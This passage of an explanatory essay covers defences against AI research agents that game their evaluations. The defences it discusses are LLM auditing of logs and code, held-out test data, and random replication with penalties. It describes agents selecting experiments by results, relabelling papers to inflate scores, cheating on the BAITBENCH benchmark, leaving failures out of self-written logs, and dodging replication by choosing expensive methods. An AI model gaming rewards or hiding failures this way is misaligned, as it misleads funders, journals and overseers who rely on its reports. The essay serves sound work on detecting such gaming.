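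Luo and colleagues used a language model to detect four kinds of flaw in automated research, including the selection of experiments by their test results. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Journals could require these files at little expense, but an auditor that is wrong about a quarter of the time will wrongly flag some honest authors and miss some dishonest ones. The platform that runs the agent has to write the logs, because an agent that writes its own can leave out the failures.

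Auditors also need to know what to look for. The company in the A/B testing paper checks completed sessions for searches across metrics and time windows, exclusions added after the results, and experiments extended after someone has seen interim results. A fixed list like this will miss some choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites an experiment in which about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from agents' analyses did not fit the researchers' categories, including one that changed a study's conclusion.

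### Testing on data the agent never held

Another way to make searching harmless is to test its result on fresh data. The agent explores one part of a dataset freely and submits a single analysis, which someone else runs on the part the agent never received. An effect found by searching noise then has only a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction.

Hidden data exposed the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH*. On the classification task, runs that the judges classed as cheating had a median accuracy 25 percentage points lower on the hidden data than on the public test. The gap was half a percentage point for the other runs.

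Holding back half the participants for the final test leaves that test with a smaller sample. If it would have 80% power with all the participants, it has 51% with half of them. This may be acceptable for a large online survey, but it could rule out any useful result in a study of a rare disease. The held-back data also lose their value if the agent can submit repeatedly and see the outcome each time, because it can then search that half as well.

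A hidden half of the data also does not replace a replication. It comes from the same participants, measures and laboratory, so a faulty questionnaire will produce the same false result in both halves.

### Replicating a random sample

Actual replications are the only outcome an agent can't improve by editing, searching or relabelling, provided it has no influence over who runs them. But they are far too slow to serve as the reward for every paper. The Center for Open Science reports that the number of scientific publications per year grew from just under 4 million in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024, and expects evaluation to become the bottleneck as AI produces more research.

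Replicating a small random sample of papers is enough to catch severe gaming. Suppose an agent submits many papers like the relabelled one in the worked example, each with a score of 0.91 but a real chance of replicating of 35%. Ten replications would produce six or fewer successes 97% of the time, compared with about 1% if the scores were right. Subtle inflation is much harder to detect. If the agent had only rewritten its papers, raising their scores to 0.45, it would take about 200 replications to have an 80% chance of noticing.

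Random replications can also change the agent's incentives directly. Suppose a funder replicates one paper in ten and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever a replication fails. The penalty would have to be about 14 times the highest possible score to reduce the relabelled paper's expected reward to zero. With that penalty, the honest paper from the larger study would still earn about 0.50 on average.

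But such a large penalty would also punish honest work, because one in five replications of the larger study would fail, mostly by chance and not because the interaction was false. An agent would then have a strong reason to test only obvious hypotheses. Replicating more papers would allow a smaller penalty, but each replication in the example needs another 640 participants.

The sample of studies chosen for replication also has to be random. If replicators take only studies that are cheap to repeat, as they often have in the large projects, an agent can avoid replication by choosing expensive methods or participants who are hard to reach.
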